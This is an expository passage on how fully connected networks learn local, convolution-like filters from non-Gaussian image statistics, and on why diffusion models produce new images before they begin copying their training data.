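Convolutional networks have small, repeated filters by design. A fully connected network starts without them, and nothing in it specifies which pixels are neighbors. If we shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way and shuffled the initial weights to match, training would end with the same weights in shuffled positions. If a fully connected network develops small, repeated filters, their spatial arrangement must therefore come from the data.

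Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, found that fully connected networks can learn a convolutional structure from artificial images. They looked for filters that each cover a small region, have the same shape at different positions, and together cover the whole image.

### Two classes of random texture

The images in their main experiment are 28-by-28 grids that contain no objects. Nearby pixels tend to have similar values, and this similarity extends twice as far in one class as in the other. The network has to tell the two classes apart. Ingrosso and Goldt made each image in three steps:

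1. Draw a random value for every pixel from a bell curve, so that two pixels a distance d apart have a correlation of e^(−(d/ξ)²). The correlation length ξ is 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other.
2. Multiply each value by a number g, called the gain, and apply a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1.
3. Rescale the result so that every pixel has a variance of 1.

The gain controls how sharp the edges are. At a gain of 3, the second step turns values of 0.5 and 1 into 0.87 and 0.997. Most pixels therefore end up near one of the two extremes, and the image consists of light and dark patches with sharp borders. At a very low gain, the second step is almost linear, and the image stays blurry.

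The grid wraps around at its edges, and correlations depend only on distance, so every shifted copy of an image is as likely as the original. Convolutional networks are designed for data with this translation symmetry.

The network had 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output. Ingrosso and Goldt initialized the first layer with independent random weights and kept the output weights fixed. They drew a new image for every SGD step, so the network could not memorize a training set. The network reached more than 98% accuracy.

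### Receptive fields that cover the image

A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of its incoming weights, here arranged as a 28-by-28 picture. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how concentrated these weights are:

IPR = Σw⁴ / (Σw²)²

If n weights are equal and the rest are zero, the IPR is 1/n. It is 1 for a single pixel, 0.11 for a 3-by-3 patch and about 0.001 for a uniform field over the whole image. A wave across the image scores about 0.002. The IPR does not depend on the weights' positions, so nine scattered pixels also score 0.11, and only the pictures show whether the large weights are adjacent.

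About half of the neurons developed localized receptive fields, with large weights in one small region, and detected the class with the longer correlation length. The other neurons detected the class with the shorter correlation length, and their weights oscillated rapidly across the whole image. Only about half of the network therefore came to resemble a convolutional layer.

The localized fields had similar shapes, and their centers were spread over the image. This was clearest in a version of the task that used rows of 100 pixels and a network with 301 hidden neurons, where the fields together covered the entire row. Each neuron learned its own copy of roughly the same filter, rather than sharing weights with the others as it would in a convolutional layer.

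Ingrosso and Goldt also trained a two-layer convolutional network on the same rows, with kernels from 9 to 59 pixels wide. It learned nearly the same filter at every width, and this filter looked much like the localized fields of the fully connected network.

### The same correlations without sharp edges

A network can tell these classes apart from pairwise correlations alone. To test whether localized fields require more than these correlations, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on control images. For each class, they calculated the correlation between every pair of pixels in the finished images, then drew the control images from a Gaussian distribution with the same correlations. Averages and pairwise correlations determine a Gaussian distribution, so the control images had no other structure.

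A simple example shows how much this can remove. Suppose each pixel in a row is either 1 or −1 and matches its left neighbor 90% of the time. Neighbors then have a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the Gaussian version, each pixel is 0.8 times its left neighbor plus 0.6 times a new random number from a standard normal distribution.

| | Rows of 1 and −1 | Gaussian rows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between neighbors | 0.8 | 0.8 |
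| Correlation between pixels two apart | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average squared difference between neighbors | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Neighbors that are exactly equal | 90% | 0% |
| Neighbors that differ by 2 or more | 10% | 0.16% |
| Average product of four pixels in a row | 0.64 | 1.46 |

The first kind of row has flat stretches separated by sharp edges, while the second changes a little at every pixel. Both kinds have the same pairwise correlations between pixels, but they differ in the average products of four pixels.

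On the Gaussian control, the network was almost as accurate, but no localized fields appeared. Every neuron ended with waves across the whole image, and the IPR stayed near zero throughout training. Since the network, the training method and the pairwise correlations were the same, the difference must come from the higher-order structure of the images. Other studies now use similar controls, such as the Gaussian copies of CIFAR-10 and of a set of face photographs in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026).

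### Why edges lead to local fields

Ingrosso and Goldt explained the difference with a simplified model of a single neuron trained in very small steps. Leaving out the average over the two classes, its weights follow

dwᵢ/dt = a Σ Cᵢⱼwⱼ + b Σ Kᵢⱼₖₗ wⱼwₖwₗ

Here C contains the pairwise correlations. K is the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the average product of four pixels that pairwise correlations do not account for. K is always zero for Gaussian data, but it is 0.64 − 1.46 = −0.82 for the four neighboring pixels in the table.

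Without K, the neuron cannot form a local field. Because the correlations depend only on distance, the first term makes each frequency in the weights grow or shrink independently. The weights stop changing only when every frequency has either disappeared or has a growth rate of exactly zero, and few frequencies can have a zero growth rate at once. The field therefore ends up as a sum of a few waves, which must extend across the whole image.

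The second term favors concentrated weights. For a single pixel that is always 1 or −1, K is 1 − 3 = −2. The coefficient b is also negative with the settings Ingrosso and Goldt used, so the term pushes each weight away from zero in proportion to its cube, which means a weight twice as large is pushed eight times as hard.

K also links different pixels, but only nearby ones. In the example above, K is −1.28 for neighbors and −0.02 for pixels ten apart, if we count each of the two pixels twice. A large weight therefore strengthens its neighbors but barely affects distant weights, and the field grows into a bump. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the second term, no local field formed at any gain.

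This effect appears only after the network has learned the simpler statistics. In a task with rows of 400 pixels, networks trained on the original and Gaussian data had the same test error at first. After roughly 40,000 steps, a theory that treats the inputs as Gaussian stopped predicting the error on the original data, just as the fields began to localize. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) reports a similar order with photographs. For about the first 50 steps, a ResNet-18 trained on a Gaussian imitation of CIFAR-10 classified the real test images as well as one trained on CIFAR-10.

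### Attempts with photographs

Photographs have sharp edges too, but ordinary training on them has not given such a clear result. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, compared a small convolutional network with fully connected and locally connected versions. The locally connected version processes the same patches as the convolutional network but has separate weights at each position.

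| Network | Training method | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | SGD | 87.05% |
| Locally connected | SGD | 85.86% |
| Fully connected | SGD | 78.63% |
| Fully connected | β-LASSO | 85.19% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and removing locality lowered it by another 7.2. After training with SGD, the fully connected network's filters still covered most of the image, although neighboring weights had similar values.

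β-LASSO, a method that Neyshabur designed for this purpose, moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount at each step, then sets any weight below a threshold to exactly zero. The remaining weights clustered in small neighborhoods, and most of the accuracy gap disappeared. The method uses no information about where pixels are, but it is an explicit regularizer, and Neyshabur also used data augmentation. It encourages zeros, not repeated filters, and Neyshabur left the learning of weight sharing to future work.

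Removing weights after training can also reveal local filters. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) repeatedly trained a fully connected network without data augmentation and deleted its smallest weights. The surviving weights formed local patterns in many parts of the image. Some patterns were more common in certain places, as we would expect, because photographs are not fully translation-symmetric.

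*How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Gaussian control with this method. The network trained on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with very small images, and each of ten rounds of pruning removed 30% of the remaining weights, which left 2.8%. The surviving weights were local when the network trained on photographs but had no obvious structure when it trained on a Gaussian copy, so the control gives the same result with real images. However, pruning helped produce these filters, and deleting the same share of weights all at once gave noisier, less local ones.

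Large datasets also help, but apparently not without data augmentation. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) describes fully connected networks trained on up to 12 million photographs with augmentation, including random crops and flips. Their first-layer filters became more local as the training set grew. Without augmentation, the filters stayed largely structureless even with all 12 million images. Random crops shift the images, which brings the data closer to the translation symmetry of Ingrosso and Goldt's task. This could explain why augmentation helps, but augmentation also reduces overfitting, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

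### Non-Gaussian data that give no local fields

Higher-order structure does not always produce local fields. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) studies a single ReLU neuron on a similar two-class task and finds that whether its field becomes local depends on the excess kurtosis of each pixel. For a pixel with value x and mean zero, this is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x², minus 3. It is 0 for a normally distributed pixel, −2 for a pixel that is always 1 or −1, and positive for a pixel that is usually near zero but occasionally extreme.

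The neuron developed a local field when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and a wave when it was clearly positive. The IPR barely varied across 30 random initializations, so the data determine whether a local field appears. The initial weights did affect where the field formed, and in 26 of 28 runs on data made of 1s and −1s, the theory predicted its exact position.

Lufkin and colleagues also proved that elliptical distributions, a broad family that includes many non-Gaussian distributions, lead to waves under a condition that seems to hold in practice. For example, multiplying each Gaussian image by its own random number gives some images high contrast and others low. The resulting images can be far from Gaussian, but the scaling doesn't make their edges sharper relative to the rest of the image. For such images, K in Ingrosso and Goldt's equation consists entirely of products of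 pairwise correlations, so the second term has the same form as the first.

The condition that Lufkin and colleagues derived concerns individual pixels, so it is compatible with the results of Redman and colleagues, whose networks developed local fields although the neurons' summed inputs had positive excess kurtosis. Redman and colleagues see a conflict, but Lufkin and colleagues show that the kurtosis of a neuron's summed input is a poor predictor of what the neuron learns. With some elliptical data, this kurtosis is infinite and the neuron still learns a wave. The theory has yet to be checked against the pixel statistics of photographs.

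The single-neuron theory also predicted the results for networks of ten neurons with fixed output weights. When Lufkin and colleagues trained the output weights too, some of the fields became waves even on data that favored localization. Ingrosso and Goldt also found that, with trainable output weights, local fields appeared early but later acquired waves. The cleanest results therefore depend on keeping the output weights fixed.

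### Learning shared filters from the labels

Networks can also learn a convolutional structure from Gaussian inputs if the labels depend on such a structure. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) used a convolutional network to generate labels, then trained two other networks to reproduce them. One used a single filter at all P positions, and the other had a separate filter at each. When the positions were uncorrelated and the starting weights matched, both networks followed the same path, but the one with separate filters took exactly P times as many steps because it had to learn the same filter P times.

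Correlations between positions can reduce the advantage of weight sharing. When Mori and Weber tuned the step size to the length of training, separate filters gave lower error in short runs and a shared filter gave lower error in long ones. Locality also reduced the number of examples needed. If the convolutional network's filter was wider than the one that generated the labels, the number of examples the network needed grew as D log D instead of D, where D is the number of features at each position.

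In Ingrosso and Goldt's task, no filter generates the labels, so the network can't be learning local structure by reproducing one. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that this structure can come from the images themselves.

### The roles of the data and the optimizer

The Gaussian control is strong evidence that the pattern comes from the data. Ingrosso and Goldt used a small amount of weight decay in some supplementary runs, but it is unlikely to explain the pattern. Weight decay penalizes weights the same way regardless of pixel position, and the single-neuron equations produce local fields without it. The equations also describe training without random batches, so batch noise is not necessary either.

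It is less clear that the case shows a preference among equally good solutions. The network saw a new image at every step, so it had no fixed training set that it could fit to zero loss in many different ways. Local fields may give a lower loss on this task than waves do. One could test this by training a second network whose fields are forced to stay spread out and comparing the losses. The small drop in accuracy on the Gaussian control does not answer the question, because the images were different too.

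The experiments also cover only the first layer of small networks, and learning local structure can take a lot of data. The network that took a row of 100 pixels as input was trained on ten million examples. Its receptive fields were plain bumps, while image classifiers also learn filters for edges at particular angles. Lufkin and colleagues found no preference for orientation in their model, and *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) calls it an open challenge to design artificial data that would produce filters that are both local and oriented.

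## Image generators that generalize before they memorize

Diffusion models are the type of image generator behind Stable Diffusion and Imagen. A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on images it hasn't seen, but a diffusion model that reaches the lowest possible training loss can only copy its training images. Each new image that a diffusion model generates is therefore evidence that something kept the network from reaching that loss.

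### Making an image by removing noise

To train a diffusion model, researchers take a training image x and add random noise to every pixel:

y = x + σz

Here z is a grid of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the noise level. The network receives y and estimates x. The loss is the average squared error over all training images, noise levels and draws of z. Many models also scale down the pixel values as they add noise, or predict z instead of x, but neither difference affects the argument.

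Generation starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean image, the sampling program moves the noisy image a small part of the way toward that estimate, and the two steps repeat at decreasing noise levels, often hundreds of times. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probabilities. This average is blurry at high noise because it covers many images, and it becomes sharp as the noise falls and only a few similar images remain.

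### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, give the example of a training set with only two images, one black and one white. Let −1 stand for black and 1 for white. If the pixels of a noisy image add up to S, the white image is e^(2S/σ²) times as probable as the black one. The weighted average of the two then has the same value at every pixel:

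tanh(S/σ²)

Suppose the image has 16 pixels that add up to 1.6. At a noise level of 2, the perfect denoiser returns 0.38, a light gray that corresponds to a 69% chance of white. Moving toward this estimate raises the sum, but even if the sum stayed at 1.6, the estimate would be 0.92 at a noise level of 1 and almost exactly 1 at 0.5. The process can therefore only end at the white image if the sum is positive, or the black image if it is negative.

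The same thing happens with any finite training set. As the noise falls, the weights concentrate on a single training image, and the output becomes a copy of it. A network has to depart from the perfect denoiser to make anything new. This departure is a looser kind of implicit regularization than in the x + 2y = 5 example, where every solution had the same loss. It also needs more explanation, since most departures from the optimum would produce bad images rather than convincing new faces.

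### When good images appear and when copying begins

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed this departure during training. They used between 128 and 32,768 photographs from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, reduced to 32-by-32 grayscale. The network was a U-Net, a convolutional design that shrinks its grids and then enlarges them, with shortcuts between grids of the same size. It had about 4 million weights and included attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. They trained it using SGD with momentum and no data augmentation.

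They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

The network started to make good images after about 100,000 training steps (τ_gen), whatever the size of the training set. It started to copy training images after about 300 steps per image in the set (τ_mem), or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 10 million for 32,768. With 1,024 images, none of the images it made were copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were at 1.62 million. By these figures, the two times coincide at about 330 training images, and with fewer than that, copying starts before the images are good.

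Wider networks reached both times sooner. Doubling the width roughly halved each of them, so the ratio between them stayed the same.

Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 512 images, using the full dataset at every step, so each network saw all its images once per step. Copying began later with more images, in proportion to their number. The delay therefore cannot be explained only by networks seeing each image less often when the training set is larger.

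Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, report a result that is hard to reconcile with this. In their U-Nets, trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, copying began at a time proportional to the number of images divided by the batch size, which is a fixed number of passes through the data. If the same rule held when each batch contained the full dataset, the time would not depend on the number of images. They used batches of 16 to 128 images and a different optimizer, so the effect of batch size may depend on the setup. Both groups agree that, at a fixed batch size, the delay grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

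Large steps can also stop training from settling at the perfect denoiser, which is usually a sharp minimum, as in the earlier results on the edge of stability. In Marion and Wu's runs, larger steps improved the best image quality. Copying began earlier, but by less than the increase in step size would suggest. These effects appeared during training, but the stability argument describes only where training can end.

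### Why more images delay copying

Bonnaire and colleagues explained the delay with a two-layer model they could solve exactly. The first layer keeps its random weights, and only the second learns. The data are random points from a bell curve in d dimensions. Training splits into independent directions, and the error in each shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the speed of that direction. If one direction has speed 1 and another 0.001, training has removed 99.3% of the error in the first by t = 5, but only 0.5% in the second.

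The learning speeds come from the eigenvalues of a matrix that measures how the p hidden units vary together. When p is much larger than the number of images n, and n is much larger than d, these eigenvalues form two main groups. The time needed to learn a direction is proportional to p/d divided by that direction's eigenvalue.

| Group | Size of eigenvalues | Learning time | Effect on the network |
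|---|---|---|---|
| Large eigenvalues | About p/d | Constant | Training and test loss both fall |
| Small eigenvalues | About p/n | Proportional to n/d | Training loss falls, test loss rises |

Adding images therefore slows only the second group. The delay comes from gradient descent learning some directions much faster than others, which is also why stopping early can act like a penalty. It does not depend on weight decay, because the model has no penalty in its loss.

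In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) give a more intuitive reason for the factor of n. At low noise, the noisy versions of different training images hardly overlap. Learning to pull inputs toward one face therefore lowers the error only on noisy versions of that face. These make up 1/n of the training data, so the gradient is only 1/n as strong. Learning what faces have in common lowers the error on all faces in the training set. Favero and colleagues proved a version of this for kernel methods, which behave like very wide networks whose weights barely change during training.

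*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the evidence from real networks by finding the same two groups of eigenvalues in U-Nets. Adding a penalty that acted only on the small eigenvalues suppressed copying. These small eigenvalues appear only when training combines each image with several different draws of noise, and their directions match the noise patterns attached to individual images.

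### Smooth functions first

Bonnaire and colleagues think the delay probably results from spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. To see the connection, suppose the data are single numbers instead of images. All values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the training set is 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. At very low noise, the perfect denoiser for this training set rounds every input to the nearest of the ten values, so its graph is a staircase.

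This staircase is the sum of a straight line and a sawtooth. The straight line is nearly the right answer for new data, because a number with very little noise needs almost no correction. The sawtooth comes only from the particular training values. With 1,000 training values instead of ten, it has 1,000 teeth, each a hundred times narrower and shallower. A network that starts with low frequencies learns the line long before the sawtooth, and more training data raise the sawtooth's frequency further.

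Frequency here means how quickly the denoiser's output changes as its input changes, not the fine detail within a picture. A denoiser can therefore be smooth in this sense and still produce faces with sharp edges.

### Two networks that learn the same denoiser

If a network has learned what faces have in common, a second network trained on different faces should learn the same thing. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested this by training pairs of U-Nets on separate sets of CelebA faces, then generating images from both with the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images each, the two networks copied their own training faces. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of those faces. With 100,000, they produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble the images in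 either set.

To see what the networks had learned, Kadkhodaie and colleagues computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. They had removed all additive constants from the networks, so near any given input the network acts like multiplication by this matrix. Since the matrix is also roughly symmetric, they could write the output as

f(y) = Σ λₖ⟨y, eₖ⟩eₖ

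Each eₖ is a pattern the size of the image. The network keeps a pattern when λₖ is near 1 and removes it when λₖ is near 0. In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the face and filled its smooth areas, and patterns with smaller λₖ had higher frequencies. The patterns changed with the input image, unlike the fixed waves in the theory of linear convolutional networks.

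Such patterns suit photographs, so to test whether the images alone explained them, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a single disk that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns and remove the rest. The network also kept some waves along the disk's edge and across the background, which let noise through. Since these extra waves made denoising worse, they must come from the network or its training. They also shuffled the pixels of every face image in the same way, and denoising became much worse. The same shuffle would have made no difference to a fully connected network.

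Kadkhodaie and colleagues suspect that convolution produces the waves and that the ReLUs adapt them to each image. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the idea that architecture plays a role, finding wave-like structure in convolutional U-Nets but apparently not in transformer-based diffusion models.

It is less clear from the experiment why the networks stopped copying. They may have been too small to store the images, since they had 7.6 million weights and 100,000 images of 80 by 80 pixels contain 640 million pixels. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also compared the networks only after training, so we don't know whether longer training would have led to copies.

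### New images as mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that has the two built-in properties of convolutional networks, locality and shift symmetry. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch of the same size in the training images, then averages the center pixels of those training patches. A training patch q gets a weight proportional to

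e^(−‖p − q‖²/2σ²)

where p is the noisy patch.

With the black and white training images and 3-by-3 patches, the estimate is still tanh(S/σ²), but S covers only nine pixels, so one corner of the image can turn white while another turns black. Every pixel in the final image is black or white and matches the majority of its own patch. Stripes meet this condition if they are two pixels wide but not if they are one pixel wide. The number of possible final images grows exponentially with the size of the grid, although the training set has only two images.

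Shift symmetry alone would produce only shifted copies of whole training images. Locality lets patches from different images combine, and shift symmetry lets those patches appear in new places.

Kamb and Ganguli gave this denoiser and trained convolutional networks the same starting noise and compared each pair of resulting images. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the median r² (the share of variation in pixel values that the theory accounts for) was between 0.89 and 0.96. The theory also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the image develop independently and can produce the wrong number of legs.

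These predictions are impressive, but they depend on a patch size that Kamb and Ganguli measured in the trained networks at each noise level. For U-Nets trained on CelebA, a version without shift symmetry worked better, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across photographs. The match was weaker for a U-Net with attention layers, at 0.77 on CIFAR-10, but still closer than the 0.48 for a perfect copying denoiser. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* describes a related method that combines local denoisers to imitate trained networks.

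Researchers disagree about whether the locality comes from convolution. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, showed that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure, is local in much the same way. Its locality comes from correlations between pixels and changed drastically on specialized datasets. In the previous section, pairwise correlations were not enough to give a classifier local fields. A denoiser becomes local more easily because it must estimate each pixel separately, and the neighboring pixels are usually the best clues.

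### How training time and architecture fit together

Locality explains what the new images look like, and the length of training determines when copies replace them. Which of the two prevents copying depends on the network. The ResNets that Kamb and Ganguli tested compute each output pixel from at most a 17-by-17 region of a 32-by-32 image. They cannot compute the perfect denoiser for whole images however long they train, so their architecture alone prevents copying.

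Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Net can use the whole image. It generates new faces after 190,000 training steps and copies training images after 1.62 million. Its architecture is the same at both points, so architecture cannot explain the difference. Architecture still matters in their account, because above some number of training images, which depends on the network, the network can no longer represent the perfect denoiser and never starts copying.

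Kamb and Ganguli's U-Nets fall between these cases. They can also use the whole image, but the patch theory predicted their outputs well, so they rely mainly on local information even though their architecture doesn't force them to. If the two accounts are compatible, the patch theory should fit such a network well at first and worse once the network starts copying training images. Measuring the fit throughout a long training run would test this.

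### Copying in larger models

Favero and colleagues found the same delay in much larger networks. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and the time until copying again grew in proportion to the number of images. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% with the largest set to 100% with smaller ones. When they stopped training on 16,384 images just before copying would have begun, the network made no copies and reached an FID of 5.4. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a subset of captioned web images, the kind of data it was built on.

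Marion and Wu varied the number of weights from 3 million to 201 million. Larger networks started copying sooner, but the best images they made before that point were also better, which a simple trade-off between capacity and originality would not predict. They argue that the absence of widespread copying in large generators is mostly explained, because reaching that stage would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows. However, *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) still describes whether and why diffusion models truly generalize as unresolved.

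Stopping training before a network begins to copy its training images may also offer less protection than it seems to. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks on sets of 1,024 CelebA faces and compared the images that networks with separate training sets generated from the same noise. The images became more alike at first, then started to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum. By the time it did, some generated faces had features that closely resembled those of the nearest training faces, although almost none met the usual definition of a copy.

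Favero and colleagues had reported that two such networks agree until copying begins. They followed only one pair, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues saw large differences between runs, so the earlier experiment may have missed a small drift. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also found the drift in a simple formula that involves no network or training, so it is not specific to gradient descent.

Large commercial models can also copy some training images without copying most of them. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues got Imagen to reproduce some of its training images almost exactly, although its developers had reported no overfitting. Favero and colleagues' argument suggests one possible reason. An image that appears 100 times in the training set contributes 100 times as much to the loss as an image that appears once, so the network should learn to copy it about 100 times sooner. Training could then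 last long enough for the network to memorize the most repeated images but be far too short for it to memorize a typical one.
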